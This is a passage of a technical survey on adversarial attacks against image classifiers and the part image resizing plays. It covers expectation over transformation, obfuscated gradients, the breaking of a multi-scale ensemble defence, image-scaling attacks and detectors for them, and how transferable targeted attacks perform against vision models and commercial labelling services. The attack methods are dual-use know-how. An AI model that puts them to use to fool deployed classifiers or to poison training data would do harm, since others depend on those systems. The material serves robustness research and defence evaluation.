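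The general method is expectation over transformation, which Athalye, Engstrom and colleagues (2017) introduced in *Synthesizing Robust Adversarial Examples*. For an untargeted attack against random resizing, the attacker looks for the perturbation that solves

$$\max_{|\delta|\le\epsilon}\ \mathbb{E}_{s\sim S}\Big[L\big(f(R_s(x+\delta)),\,y\big)\Big].$$

Here R_s resizes the image by the relative scale s, S is the distribution from which the defence draws its sizes, and 𝔼 is the average over those draws. The attacker can average over random padding in the same way. At each step, the attacker draws only a few sizes at random, computes the gradient through the resizing for each one, and averages the gradients. Because the objective is an average, the finished perturbation may still fail at some sizes.

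According to the review *Adversarial Examples in Modern Machine Learning* (2019), the method was originally meant to make attacks survive changes such as rescaling, rotation and noise, not to defeat defences. Such changes matter when someone prints an attacked image or builds an attacked object and then photographs it from different angles.

Random defences also hinder an ordinary attack in a second way, and averaging helps here too. Each gradient comes from a single random draw, so successive steps can pull in different directions and the attack makes little progress. The textbook *Trustworthy Machine Learning* (2023) classes this as one of three kinds of "obfuscated gradients", along with gradients that are missing or wrong and gradients that grow or shrink out of control. A defence of this type can look strong because the standard attack fails to find adversarial examples that still exist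 within the budget.

The term "obfuscated gradients" comes from Athalye, Carlini and Wagner's *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (2018). They examined nine defences, including random resizing, that a leading machine-learning conference had accepted that year. Under each paper's own assumptions about the attacker, they circumvented six completely and one partially. For defences that used randomness, they averaged the gradient over that randomness. Evaluations that took the defence into account in this way found far less protection than the original tests had.

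The attacker may not even need to know which transformation the defence uses. *Understanding and Enhancing the Transferability of Adversarial Examples* (2018) reports on attacks designed to withstand only random noise in the image. Other image transformations undid these attacks much less often than they undid ordinary attacks.

### Several sizes in one input

Fort and Lakshminarayanan (2024), in *Ensemble everything everywhere*, use several sizes at once instead of drawing one at random. They worked with CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, which contain 32 × 32 pictures with 10 and 100 labels. They copy each picture at 32, 16, 8 and 4 pixels a side, enlarge the smaller copies back to 32, and stack all four, so the network receives 12 colour values at every position instead of 3. They also add noise before and after the enlargement, shift each copy by up to 3 pixels, and slightly change the contrast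 and colour. The network, a ResNet-152 already trained on ImageNet, learns to classify the stack.

Fine perturbations are less useful against the smallest copy, because each of its values represents an 8 × 8 block of the original. If the shrinking averages the block, a perturbation with random signs keeps only about an eighth of its strength. An attacker who wants to influence every copy therefore does better with coarse patterns. Fort and Lakshminarayanan found that attacks on their models changed the pictures in ways people could recognize, such as adding features of the target class.

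Fort and Lakshminarayanan also take predictions from several layers inside the network, because they found that the inner layers often still predict the true label after an attack has fooled the final one. They combine these predictions with a rule called CrossMax, which subtracts the highest score within each layer, then the highest score for each label across the layers. For each label, it then uses one of the resulting scores, such as the third highest, so that a single layer with an extreme score can't determine the result.

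Fort and Lakshminarayanan reported about 72% accuracy on CIFAR-10 and 48% on CIFAR-100 under AutoAttack, a standard suite of attacks, at a budget of 8/255. Most robust classifiers reach such accuracy by training on attacked images, but they had not trained theirs this way. With a little of this training, its accuracy rose to about 78% and 51%, higher than the best published results at the time.

Zhang, Schlarmann and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating the Robustness of the "Ensemble Everything Everywhere" Defense*, trained their own models with the published code and strengthened the attack step by step. The table gives the accuracy in per cent on 100 test pictures, averaged over ten runs:

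| Attack | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 88.9 | 64.1 |
| AutoAttack | 61.8 | 47.9 |
| Ordinary iterative attack, 500 steps | 54.0 | 34.6 |
| Same, computed on a copy without CrossMax | 32.6 | 22.2 |
| Same, with gradients averaged over the randomness | 27.5 | 19.5 |
| Same, with more random draws and a different loss | 11.3 | 13.8 |

Adding a second attack and counting the more successful of the two for each picture lowered the accuracy to 10.9% and 13.6%. The starting accuracy of 61.8% for CIFAR-10 is below the 72% in the original paper because that paper's best models were larger, had trained for longer, and were not public.

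Zhang and colleagues ran two checks that explain why AutoAttack had missed so many adversarial examples. First, they plotted the loss around a picture and found it full of spikes. The loss became smooth when they fixed the random choices, and mostly smooth when they averaged over them. Second, they rebuilt the classifier's last layer so that every picture was certain to have an adversarial example nearby. The original evaluation's attack found one for only 60% of the pictures.

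We can't tell from the table how much protection came from using multiple sizes. Of the steps that Zhang and colleagues added after AutoAttack, leaving CrossMax out of the attacker's copy lowered accuracy on CIFAR-10 the most, by 21.4 points, and that step is unrelated to image size. Averaging over the randomness lowered accuracy by another 5.1 points, but that randomness included noise, shifts and colour changes. The last step combined more averaging with other improvements.

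The first version of this evaluation ran the attack in several stages and measured each stage's perturbation limit from the previous stage's output rather than from the original image, so the total perturbation could grow to ten times the permitted size. Fort found the error, and the figures above come from the corrected version, which saves the attacked images and checks them with a separate program.

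### When the resizing is the weak point

An image-scaling attack exploits the step in which software shrinks a photograph to the network's input size. The attacker alters a large photograph so that it looks unchanged at full size but turns into a different picture when the software shrinks it. Quiring, Klein and colleagues (2020), in *Adversarial Preprocessing*, write the task as

$$\min_{\Delta}\ \lVert\Delta\rVert_2^2\quad\text{subject to}\quad \lVert \mathrm{scale}(A_0+\Delta)-B\rVert_\infty\le\epsilon,$$

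where A₀ is the photograph, B is the small picture that the attacker wants to appear, and ε is the largest permitted error in that small picture. No classifier appears in the formula. The attacker needs only the scaling method and the output size, and can work out both by sending test images if they aren't public. A classifier with perfect resistance to adversarial examples would still give the attacker's label, because it would be correctly labelling the picture it received.

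The attack works because many scaling methods ignore most of the photograph's pixels. Let β be the old width divided by the new width, and σ the width in pixels of the window from which the software computes each new pixel. At most a fraction (σ/β)² of the photograph's pixels can affect the result. Shrinking a photograph from 896 to 224 pixels a side gives β = 4, so nearest-neighbour scaling (σ = 1) uses one pixel in 16, and bilinear scaling in OpenCV and TensorFlow (σ = 2) uses at most one in four. The attacker writes the hidden picture into those pixels. This is deliberate aliasing, as in the images with three hidden pictures described earlier. The hidden picture is tied to one output size because a different size would use different pixels.

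Quiring and colleagues tested the attack with ImageNet photographs and VGG19, and asked 36 people what they saw in the altered photographs. With OpenCV and TensorFlow, most people missed the hidden picture once β was above 5. With bilinear or bicubic scaling in the Pillow library, the participants always noticed it. Pillow widens its window as the reduction gets stronger, so an attacker has to change far more of the photograph.

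The simplest defence is area scaling, which averages all the pixels in each block with equal weight. When β is 4, each block has 16 pixels. To raise a new pixel by 100, an attacker only has to change one pixel by 100 under nearest-neighbour scaling. Under area scaling, the changes in the block have to add up to 1,600, for instance by raising every pixel by 100. Quiring and colleagues designed two attacks against area scaling, one that spread the change over the block and one that changed as few pixels as possible. Both always produced the intended label, but the hidden picture was visible in every altered photograph. Attackers couldn't conceal it even when they could choose the most suitable photograph for each hidden picture.

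Area scaling leaves faint traces of the hidden picture, which can still cause a wrong label, though not the one the attacker chose. Quiring and colleagues therefore propose a filter that takes each pixel the scaling method would use and replaces it with the median of its neighbours. The filter restored the original prediction for at least 99.6% of the altered photographs. To shift a median, an attacker must change about half the pixels in the neighbourhood, which leaves visible traces.

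These defences close off the image-scaling attack, but they don't stop ordinary adversarial examples, which can use coarser patterns that survive averaging.

*On the Detection of Image-Scaling Attacks in Machine Learning* (Quiring, Müller and Rieck, 2023) compares ways to detect the attack, because preventing it doesn't reveal that someone tried it. The altered pixels lie on a regular grid, which produces peaks at predictable places in the image's frequency spectrum, a description of the image as a sum of waves. A detector that looked for these peaks classified every test photograph correctly when the attack replaced the whole picture. Another detector, which compared each photograph with a copy cleaned by a median filter, was 99.8% accurate.

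Small changes are harder to find. In *Backdooring and Poisoning Neural Networks with Image-Scaling Attacks*, Quiring and Rieck (2020) hid a small black square that would appear only after the image was shrunk. Two earlier detectors missed it because the rest of the image was unchanged. The best detector in the 2023 study, which measured how strong the spectrum was around the expected peaks, was 89.8% accurate on changes of this kind.

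The frequency detectors also lost accuracy when the attacker knew about them. An attacker who added false peaks to the spectrum reduced the previously perfect detector's accuracy to 61.9%, while 99.3% of the attacks still produced the intended label. The altered photographs lost some brightness and contrast. Quiring, Müller and Rieck expect detectors that compare pixels directly to withstand attackers who know about them when the whole picture changes, and recommend using both kinds together. They base this expectation on the earlier tests of the median filter and on how scaling works, and report no new attack on the pixel comparisons.

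### One perturbation with a different label at each size

An attacker can also use the classifier's gradients to make a perturbation depend on image size on purpose. Tan, Cai and Asif (2024), in *Transformation-Dependent Adversarial Attacks*, chose several sizes s₁, s₂, … and a separate target label yᵢ for each, and looked for a single perturbation that solves

$$\min_{|\delta|\le\epsilon}\ \sum_i L\big(f(R_{s_i}(x+\delta)),\,y_i\big).$$

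This is almost the same objective as in expectation over transformation. If every yᵢ is the same label, the attacker gets a perturbation that works at all the chosen sizes. If the labels differ, resizing the image changes which of them the classifier predicts.

Tan and colleagues attacked 1,000 pictures of 224 × 224 pixels with a budget of 10/255. They used three random target labels, one each for 112, 224 and 336 pixels a side. The table gives the targeted success rate in per cent on the same network that they used to compute the perturbation:

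| Network | 112 pixels | 224 pixels | 336 pixels |
|---|---|---|---|
| VGG-19 | 99.5 | 100.0 | 100.0 |
| ResNet-50 | 96.8 | 99.7 | 99.6 |
| Inception-v3 | 76.7 | 91.3 | 84.0 |
| ViT-L/16 | 77.6 | 95.2 | 91.6 |
| ViT-L/32 | 61.7 | 76.7 | 71.8 |

The last two rows show vision transformers with patches of 16 and 32 pixels. In another example, the picture was labelled correctly at its original size but incorrectly at half and double size, so randomly resizing it as a defence would cause an error.

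Tan and colleagues do not settle how one perturbation can produce several labels, each at a different image size, but a rough calculation shows why it is possible. Suppose the best signs for the perturbation at three sizes are unrelated, and at each pixel value the attacker uses the sign that is best for at least two of them. The perturbation then matches the best signs for each size at 75% of the values and opposes them at 25%. If all the gradients are equally strong, it has half the effect at each size of an attack designed for that size alone. That may be enough, because single-size attacks are often much stronger than necessary. With 25 unrelated sizes, the perturbation would have only about 16% of the effect. Tan and colleagues tried up to 25 labels and found that the success rate dropped as they added more. Of the three networks they compared, ResNet-50 could be made to produce the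 most labels and ViT-L/16 the fewest.

The link between size and label was specific to the network used in the attack. On a different network, the losses for the three target labels followed similar curves as the size changed, with no dip at the size chosen for each label. For their transfer tests, Tan and colleagues drew sizes from ranges, such as 0.9 to 1.1, because earlier work suggested this could help. Targeted success rates on four other networks were between 12.1% and 67.8% at a budget of 8/255. It isn't clear from their description whether each range still had its own label.

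How a perturbation responds to resizing depends on how the attacker optimised it. On the same network, a perturbation can fail after a one-pixel enlargement, keep working over a range of sizes, or produce a different label at each size, depending on which sizes and labels the attacker included in the objective. The resizing method limits what the attacker can achieve, because no optimisation can preserve a pattern that averaging cancels. But an attack's failure after resizing is not by itself evidence that the classifier is robust, since the attacker may not have optimised for that size.

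## Why do attacks computed over many image sizes often transfer better?

Changing the image size at every step makes it harder for an attack to rely on quirks of the surrogate that other networks don't share. In one large comparison, this raised the success rate of targeted attacks from under 1% to about 60%. Other random distortions produce much of the same gain, so most of it isn't specific to size. The gain also depends on the surrogate, and random resizing weakens attacks computed on surrogates trained to resist adversarial examples.

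### Four ways to vary the size

The oldest of these attacks is Diverse Inputs. Gu and colleagues credit it to a 2019 paper by Xie, who had earlier helped to build the random-resizing defence described above. The attack uses nearly the same operation as the defence. At each step, the attacker computes the gradient on

$$T(x)=\begin{cases}x & \text{with probability } 1-p\\ \mathrm{pad}(\mathrm{resize}(x)) & \text{with probability } p\end{cases}$$

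The version common in targeted attacks enlarges the image slightly and places it at a random position on a larger blank canvas. A 299-pixel image might grow to 310 pixels on a 330-pixel canvas. Every step draws a new size and position, so the attack makes little progress with a perturbation that works at only one of them. Gu and colleagues report that raising p improves transfer and lowers the success rate on the surrogate by much less.

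The resized variant shrinks the whole canvas back to the original dimensions. In the example, the picture ends up about 281 pixels wide (310 × 299/330), with a blank border. The network therefore receives a smaller picture than the original, while ordinary Diverse Inputs gives it a larger one. Gu and colleagues include the padding in their written description, but their formula for this variant only shrinks the image and enlarges it again, which would just blur it.

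In plain resizing, the attacker enlarges or shrinks the image and feeds it to the surrogate at its new size, without placing it on a canvas. A convolutional network such as ResNet-50 can accept images of different sizes because it averages its final features over all positions. The drawback is that larger images take more computation, since doubling the width and height quadruples the number of pixels.

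The base operation of S4ST, the attack that Liu and colleagues propose, avoids this problem by keeping the image dimensions fixed. With probability 0.9, it draws a relative scale s uniformly between 1/r and r, where r is a setting of the attack. If s is below 1, the operation shrinks the image, places it at a random position in the original frame, and fills the rest with zeros. If s is above 1, it cuts out a random square patch and enlarges it to the original dimensions. For a 299-pixel image, s = 0.8 shrinks the image to 239 pixels before padding, and s = 1.5 enlarges a 199-pixel patch to 299 pixels. With r = 1.7, the scale ranges from 0.59 to 1.7, so about 63% of the resized images are enlargements.

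### How much resizing helps targeted attacks

Liu and colleagues compared these operations on 1,000 images of 299 × 299 pixels, each with an assigned target label. They computed every attack on ResNet-50 with a budget of 16/255 and 900 steps, then tested it on 14 victim models, seven of them convolutional networks and seven vision transformers. The table gives the average targeted success rate in per cent:

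| Input transformation | Success rate |
|---|---|
| None | 0.8 |
| Diverse Inputs, usual settings | 22.4 |
| Resized variant, usual settings | 27.3 |
| Diverse Inputs, tuned | 36.6 |
| Resized variant, tuned | 41.7 |
| Both combined, so that images grow and shrink | 56.8 |
| Plain resizing in both directions | 57.2 |
| Base operation of S4ST, best setting | 61.6 |

The choice of sizes accounts for the largest differences between attacks. Tuning alone added about 14 points to each of the older methods, and both enlarging and shrinking the image added another 15 to the better one. Once an attack did both over a wide range, the details of padding and cropping changed the result by less than 5 points.

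The base operation's lead over plain resizing may be smaller than it appears in the table. Its 61.6% is the best result from several settings, and an attacker who can't test on the victims wouldn't know which setting to choose. When Liu and colleagues selected settings for the full S4ST attack without using any victim, they got a range of r = 1.7. With that range, the base operation alone reached 58.2%, about the same as plain resizing. Its clearer advantage is speed, since it takes barely longer than an attack with no transformation.

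Both attacks succeeded more often against the convolutional networks than against the transformers, a difference the averages don't show. Diverse Inputs at its usual settings succeeded on 32.8% of images against the convolutional networks and 12.0% against the transformers. The resized variant succeeded on 39.4% and 15.3%. Varying the size therefore doesn't remove the advantage of attacking networks built like the surrogate.

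The full S4ST attack adds random flips and colour changes, and applies the base operation separately to blocks of the image. Its average success rate was 83.0%, with 92.3% on the convolutional networks and 73.8% on the transformers. When Liu and colleagues used a vision transformer as the surrogate, the attack succeeded more often on transformers (81.6%) than on convolutional networks (50.3%).

They also sent attacked images to the image-labelling services of Google, Microsoft and Baidu. They used 100 images with five target labels each, and counted an attack as successful if the service returned the target label or a close equivalent. Attacks computed on ResNet-50 alone succeeded 69.6% of the time, and attacks computed on several surrogates together succeeded 91.7% of the time. Attacks succeeded less often against victim networks designed to resist attacks or distortions. The targeted success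 rate averaged 46.1% over ten such networks and was 2.2% on one of them.

### Why the figures differ between experiments

Liu and colleagues report 57.2% for plain resizing in the comparison above and 58.0% in a second experiment, where they tested it against other simple distortions. The second experiment used an intensity setting of 0.8, which by their definition allows relative scales between about 0.45 and 2.2. The small difference between the two figures may come from the range of sizes or from the random draws.

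Earlier studies of targeted transfer usually stopped after 300 steps. Liu and colleagues use 900 because attacks with strong transformations keep improving for longer. The extra steps favour those attacks in their comparison.

Success rates also depend on the software. Jiang and Chen ran nominally the same untargeted attack, from the same surrogate to the same victim, with two public code libraries. The success rate was 68.6% with one and 42.2% with the other. The libraries prepare images differently and have different defaults for the number of steps and the step size. The 26.4-point gap is larger than most improvements that papers in this field report, so success rates are only comparable within a single experiment.

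### Overfitting and the averaging of gradients

The usual explanation for all of these attacks is the comparison with overfitting introduced earlier. Suppose the surrogate's gradient at one pixel value is a + b, where a is a part that other networks share and b is a part peculiar to the surrogate. An attack on the unchanged image follows a + b at every step and ends up fitting both. Suppose also that resizing the image leaves a mostly intact but changes b at random. The average over n resized versions then keeps a, while the typical size of the other part falls to

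$$\frac{|b|}{\sqrt{n}}.$$

If the shared part, a, is 1 and the surrogate's own part, b, is 3, then b dominates the gradient of a single image. Averaging over 25 versions shrinks b to 0.6, so the shared part dominates. This example only illustrates why averaging could help, because the two parts aren't labelled in real gradients and the random parts at different sizes won't be fully independent.

An attack that uses one random version of the image per step still averages over many versions, because its momentum term carries over the gradients of earlier steps. After 900 steps, it has combined the gradients of 900 random versions, although the image itself changes between steps.

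Targeted attacks have a further problem that random resizing relieves. With the standard loss, the gradient with respect to the network's final features is

$$(p_t-1)\,w_t+\sum_{i\neq t}p_i\,w_i,$$

where p_i is the surrogate's confidence in label i, w_i is the set of weights for that label, and t is the target label. Once the surrogate is almost certain of the target, p_t is close to 1 and every other p_i is close to 0, so the gradient nearly vanishes. Liu and colleagues found that an attack on the unchanged image reaches this state quickly, while the victims still barely respond. A new random size lowers the surrogate's confidence again and gives the attack something left to improve.

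The vanishing gradient can't fully explain why using many image sizes often improves transfer. Every attack in the table above, including the one that succeeded on only 0.8% of images, used a loss function designed to reduce this problem. Liu and colleagues also tested other specialized losses and found that none worked well without an input transformation.

Like the Scale-Invariant Method, *Frontend Response-Oriented Input Transformation for Transferable Adversarial Attacks* (Liu, Ye and colleagues, 2026) treats each transformation followed by the surrogate as a separate classifier. These classifiers share all their learned weights, so they differ only in how the network responds to the different inputs. Two copies of an image that look different to a person add little if the network's first layers respond to them in the same way. For the attack to transfer, the differences must also matter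 to other networks. As a first check, Liu, Ye and colleagues compared the early responses of a convolutional network and a vision transformer to the same distorted images, and found that both often emphasized the same object parts and edges. They present this as motivation for their attack and don't claim that similar early responses are enough to cause transfer.

### When random resizing makes transfer worse

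If averaging works by removing noise from the gradient, it should help less when the gradient has little noise. Jiang and Chen found that it can then even reduce transfer. They ran Diverse Inputs on ordinary surrogates and on adversarially trained ones, which are trained on attacked images to resist them. Adversarially trained networks are increasingly popular as surrogates because attacks computed on them transfer well.

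In the main test, both surrogates were ResNet-50 networks, and the attacks were untargeted, with a budget of 16/255. Here Diverse Inputs shrank the image slightly and padded it back to its original size. The table gives the success rate over 1,000 ImageNet images, in per cent:

| Victim | Ordinary surrogate, no resizing | Ordinary surrogate, Diverse Inputs | Adversarially trained surrogate, no resizing | Adversarially trained surrogate, Diverse Inputs |
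|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inception-v3 | 51.9 | 66.5 | 86.0 | 80.9 |
| ViT-B/16 | 34.9 | 49.2 | 82.3 | 75.5 |
| Swin-B | 40.9 | 54.1 | 68.6 | 55.5 |
| ConvNeXt-B | 48.3 | 64.6 | 66.9 | 50.7 |
| Average | 44.0 | 58.6 | 76.0 | 65.7 |

Diverse Inputs raised the average by 14.6 points for the ordinary surrogate and lowered it by 10.3 points for the adversarially trained one. Jiang and Chen call this the Scissors Effect because one line rises while the other falls on a graph plotted against the probability p. The adversarially trained surrogate was the better choice even with resizing.

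Even a little adversarial training of the source model can make Diverse Inputs harm transfer. Jiang and Chen attacked Swin-B using six versions of ResNet-50 that differed only in the budget of the attacks they had trained on. Diverse Inputs raised transfer by 13.0 points for the ordinary version, but lowered it by 5.5 points at a training budget of 0.5/255, 12.5 points at 2/255 and 6.6 points at 8/255. The turning point depends on the victim. With ViT-B, the change was close to zero at the two smallest budgets and clearly negative only from 2/255 upwards.

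Similarity between surrogate and victim doesn't explain the reversal. When both were ResNet-50s, an adversarially trained surrogate still lost 11.6 points against an ordinary victim, while an ordinary surrogate gained just over 1 point against adversarially trained victims. Jiang and Chen also found losses of 4.5 to 18.7 points for five surrogates produced by four adversarial training methods.

Adding Diverse Inputs to ten existing attacks gave a similar but weaker pattern. With Swin-B as the victim, it lowered the success rates of all ten attacks when the surrogate was adversarially trained, and raised the success rates of nine when the surrogate was ordinary. The ten attacks share images, networks and much of their method, and Jiang and Chen estimate that they carry about as much information as four or five independent tests. On each surrogate, only four of the ten effects were clearly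 distinguishable from zero.

### Separating resizing from shifting

Diverse Inputs changes the size of the picture and also moves it, because the padding puts it in a random place. Jiang and Chen separated the two in a factorial test, which tries each change alone, both together and neither. For this test they enlarged the images by up to 10%, because a shrunken image always needs padding and its position can't vary independently of its size. They used two ordinary surrogates and four adversarially trained ones, with three victims each. The success rates are in per cent:

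| Surrogates | Neither | Resizing only | Shifting only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 47.3 | 53.0 | 57.1 | 60.2 |
| Adversarially trained | 73.5 | 64.0 | 71.4 | 61.5 |

The effect of resizing is its average effect with and without shifting. For the adversarially trained surrogates, resizing caused a loss of 9.7 points, about four times the 2.3-point loss from shifting. For the ordinary surrogates, shifting added 8.5 points and resizing added 4.4, but using both added less than the sum of their separate gains.

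Jiang and Chen attribute the harm to interpolation, which blurs fine detail. All three kinds of interpolation they tried lowered success on the adversarially trained surrogates. Bicubic interpolation, which blurs less, lowered it about half as much as the other two. This fits their explanation, but other differences between the kinds of interpolation could also account for it.

### Noise and distortion in the gradient

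The proposed mechanism is a trade-off between bias and variance. Resizing biases the gradient by changing its direction, but averaging over random sizes reduces variance by cancelling noise. The trade-off is worthwhile for an ordinary network because its gradient is noisy. An adversarially trained network has a steadier gradient, so averaging removes little noise while resizing still distorts the gradient.

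Jiang and Chen first tested how steady the gradients were by randomly changing each pixel value by at most 1/255 and comparing the new gradient with the old one. A similarity of 1 means the two gradients point in the same direction. The average similarity was 0.64 for the ordinary ResNet-50 and 0.98 for the adversarially trained one.

They then built a simple model in which the gradient is a fixed signal plus random noise. Let ρ be the total power of the signal divided by that of the noise. The attack's alignment with the signal, where 1 is perfect, is then

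$$A_{\text{plain}}=\sqrt{\frac{\rho}{1+\rho}},\qquad A_{\text{resized}}=\frac{c}{\sqrt{1+k/\rho}}.$$

Here c is the similarity in direction between the resized signal and the original one, and k is the factor by which resizing and averaging together multiply the ratio of noise to signal. Suppose c is 0.95 and k is 0.1. Resizing then raises the alignment from 0.71 to 0.91 for a noisy gradient (ρ = 1), but lowers it from 0.99 to 0.95 for a clean one (ρ = 40). The two formulas give the same result when ρ is about 8, and resizing lowers the alignment when ρ is higher than that.

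Measurements on 15 networks broadly support the trade-off. For the ordinary ResNet-50, the average of the gradients from 20 randomly resized copies of the image had 0.057 times the variance of a single gradient on the plain image. For the adversarially trained ResNet-50, it had 1.38 times the variance, because the random resizing added more variation than the averaging removed. The distortion was almost the same for both networks. Variance fell on all six ordinary networks and rose on eight of the nine adversarially trained ones.

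The exception, the ResNet-50 trained with a budget of 8/255, doesn't fit the theory. It has the noise and distortion of an ordinary network, so Diverse Inputs should help it, yet the attack lost 6.6 points. Jiang and Chen measured averages over 20 random versions, while the attack draws only one at each step. The model also assumes a fixed linear operation, but they found that such an operation doesn't describe the resized gradients well. A related version of the model correctly predicted whether resizing would help for only two of seven new surrogates. Jiang and Chen therefore treat the mechanism as a candidate explanation and are more confident in the reversal.

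### How far the reversal extends

The effect is much smaller on 32 × 32 pixel images. On CIFAR-10, with p at its usual value of 0.5, four ordinary surrogates gained between 2.1 and 3.9 points, and two adversarially trained ones lost 4.3 and 3.6. When every step used resizing, the adversarially trained surrogates lost more, and the gain for ResNet-18, the only ordinary surrogate in that test, almost disappeared.

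Gentler resizing was still harmful. In a wider test on CIFAR-10, the nine adversarially trained surrogates lost between 4.7 and 10.8 points when the pictures were shrunk by a single pixel. The four ordinary surrogates lost 3.9 points on average from the same change, and 6.9 points when the pictures were shrunk to 60% of their width. Random resizing can therefore hurt an ordinary surrogate too if the range of sizes is badly chosen.

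The reversal did not appear on CIFAR-100. The change was between −0.1 and +1.5 points for seven surrogates, and the adversarially trained group gained slightly on average. Jiang and Chen had fixed a rule beforehand that predicts whether resizing will help from how steady the gradient is. The rule predicted the right direction for all seven new surrogates on ImageNet but for only three of the seven on CIFAR-100.

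Resizing may have little effect on small images, but the choice of victims could also explain the result. All the victims in the CIFAR-100 test were adversarially trained, while those in the main ImageNet test were ordinary. On CIFAR-10, one adversarially trained surrogate lost 6.8 points against an ordinary victim and gained 0.1 against an adversarially trained one. The experiments don't separate the two explanations, and they cover only one family of adversarial training, in which there is a limit on how much an attack can change each pixel.

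Because of this reversal, leaving Diverse Inputs on by default when testing a defence with an adversarially trained surrogate weakens the attack and makes the defence look stronger than it is.

### Counting the copies

Many attacks average the gradients of several transformed copies of the image at each step, and using more copies usually improves transfer. A new transformation tested with more copies than the others may therefore transfer better only because of the extra copies.

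For example, the multi-scale pyramid attack of Guo and colleagues keeps the original image and adds three smaller versions at each further level, made with the blurring and row-and-column sampling described earlier. With the usual three levels, it averages seven gradients per step. Guo and colleagues computed untargeted attacks on Inception-v3 and tested them on seven defended victims. Over ten steps, the pyramid succeeded on 32.8% of images on average with 70 gradients. The Scale-Invariant Method, which uses five copies with different pixel intensities, succeeded on 22.9% with 50 gradients, and Diverse Inputs, which uses one copy, succeeded on 13.0% with 10. Guo and colleagues suggest that using several scales explains the improvement, but the pyramid also used more gradients, and the comparison can't separate the two effects.

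They also found that adding Diverse Inputs to the pyramid raised the average from 32.8% to 46.0%. Diverse Inputs changes the copies without adding any, so its random resizing probably contributed something that the seven fixed versions had not.

Liu and colleagues show how much the count can matter. They ran several targeted attacks from ResNet-50 with one transformed copy per step and again with ten. H-Aug is an earlier attack that combines random transformations, and ODI is one that projects the image onto three-dimensional objects. The table gives the success rates in per cent on the convolutional victims, then on the transformers:

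| Attack | One copy | Ten copies |
|---|---|---|
| No transformation | 1.3 / 0.3 | 1.3 / 0.3 |
| ODI | 73.7 / 42.5 | 87.0 / 63.6 |
| H-Aug | 81.9 / 55.7 | 90.4 / 73.3 |
| Full S4ST | 92.3 / 73.8 | 95.8 / 83.7 |

Ten copies of an unchanged image all have the same gradient, so adding copies doesn't change the results in the first row. With one copy each, S4ST leads H-Aug by 18 points on the transformers, but H-Aug with ten copies does almost as well as S4ST with one. Comparing the attacks at those unequal counts would therefore make them look roughly equal. Even equal counts don't guarantee equal computing time, because one copy of H-Aug takes nearly four times as long to process as one of S4ST.

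Liu, Ye and colleagues control for the count when they test their own attack, which stretches and shrinks parts of the image. The attack cuts the image into three strips, draws a random score between 0.25 and 0.75 for each, and divides the original width among the strips in proportion to their scores. If a 224-pixel-wide image has three nearly equal strips and the scores are 0.25, 0.5 and 0.75, the strips become 37, 75 and 112 pixels wide. The first shrinks to about half its width and the last grows by about half. The attack can do the same to the height, and then tilts the whole image as if it were seen at an angle.

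They tried this attack and five others with 10, 17, 21, 26, 37 and 101 copies per step. Success generally rose with the number of copies, but some attacks gained more than others, so they used 21 copies for every attack in the main comparison. With ResNet-18 as the surrogate, their untargeted attack succeeded on 69.1% of images against ViT-B/16, while the others succeeded on between 46.4% and 62.2%. With ViT-B/16 as the surrogate, their attack mostly lost its lead, and an attack that varies both size and position did better on several victims. Against ResNet-50, for example, that attack succeeded on 82.4% of images and theirs on 80.4%.

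Even with equal counts, the comparison isn't entirely fair. Liu, Ye and colleagues tuned their attack for average success on convolutional networks and vision transformers of the kind used in the main comparison, but ran most of the competing attacks unmodified from a public library. Their attack also combines local resizing with the tilt, so its success doesn't show how much the resizing contributes.

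### What is specific to size

The overfitting explanation applies to any random change that alters the part of the gradient specific to the surrogate and preserves the part shared with other classifiers, so it gives no reason to prefer resizing. Showing a benefit specific to resizing would require evidence that it improves transfer more than other changes do under the same conditions.

Liu and colleagues provide the most direct evidence. They tested simple geometric and colour changes in the same targeted attack, which succeeded 58.0% of the time with resizing, 48.8% with shear (slanting the picture), 48.4% with perspective distortion and 0.8% with no transformation. Shear alone therefore produces about 84% of the gain that resizing does. The remaining 9 percentage points may be specific to size.

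Even this division is rough. Perspective distortion enlarges one side of a picture and shrinks the other, and shear stretches it along one diagonal, so both involve some resizing. Resizing also shifts most pixels. And there is no natural way to match the strength of a 2.2-fold enlargement with that of a slant.

More elaborate attacks can do as well as plain resizing. With one copy per step, an attack that shuffles and rotates blocks of the image reached 60.0% in the same study, and one that warps the image elastically reached 58.4%. But varying the intensity of the pixels gives almost none of the benefit of varying the image's size. The Scale-Invariant Method, which varies intensity, reached only 4.4% with five copies per step.

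Jiang and Chen's factorial test seems to contradict the ranking, because shifting helped ordinary surrogates more than resizing did. Several differences between the two studies could explain this. Jiang and Chen measured untargeted attacks and enlarged the images by at most 10%, while Liu and colleagues resized them to between less than half and more than twice the original size. All of Liu and colleagues' attacks also smoothed the gradient with a 5 × 5 filter, which approximates averaging over small shifts but takes less computation, and this may have reduced the benefit of further shifting. Liu and colleagues also tested the simple changes, including shifting, at increasing intensities, and resizing reached the highest success rate.

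The advantage of resizing may therefore depend on how strongly an attacker can apply it. Liu and colleagues found that shear became much less effective at high intensities, while resizing worked best over a range in which the largest image was almost five times as wide as the smallest.

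## Do features tied to particular sizes explain transfer?

Features tied to particular sizes probably explain transfer only in part. Image classifiers respond to many of the same features, and attacks that vary the image size seem to work better when the networks have trained on crops of varied size. But the best pattern size for a perturbation depends heavily on the surrogate, and changing how the surrogate is trained can nearly double the success rate with the same resizing.

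### What the hypothesis predicts

A feature is a pattern in the image that changes a network's response, such as the texture of fur or the outline of a wheel. A feature tied to a size changes the response only when its size in pixels falls within a certain range. The hypothesis is that different classifiers share many such features, and that a perturbation computed over many image sizes transfers because it affects more of these shared features.

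This differs from the averaging explanation described earlier. If the shared part of the gradient, a, and the surrogate's own part, b, can both change with the relative scale s, the gradient is

$$g_s = a_s + b_s.$$

In the averaging explanation, a_s is much the same at every size and only b_s varies. In the size-feature hypothesis, a_s itself changes with s, so an attack at a single size misses the shared parts that appear only at other sizes.

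This reasoning has a gap, because a victim normally receives the attacked image at one size. If all networks responded to the same features at exactly the same sizes, an attack at the original size would cover everything the victim responds to. The extra sizes can help only if networks differ somewhat in the sizes they respond to, so that a pattern the surrogate responds to in an enlarged image matters to some victims at the original size. That is plausible, since networks differ in their input sizes, receptive fields and patches.

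The hypothesis leads to predictions that experiments can check:

- Each victim should be most vulnerable to patterns of a certain size, whichever surrogate the attacker used.
- Changing the size of a perturbation's pattern, while keeping the same budget, should change how well it transfers.
- If networks have trained on objects of one standard size, attacks between them should gain less from resizing.

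### Content overlooked at the original size

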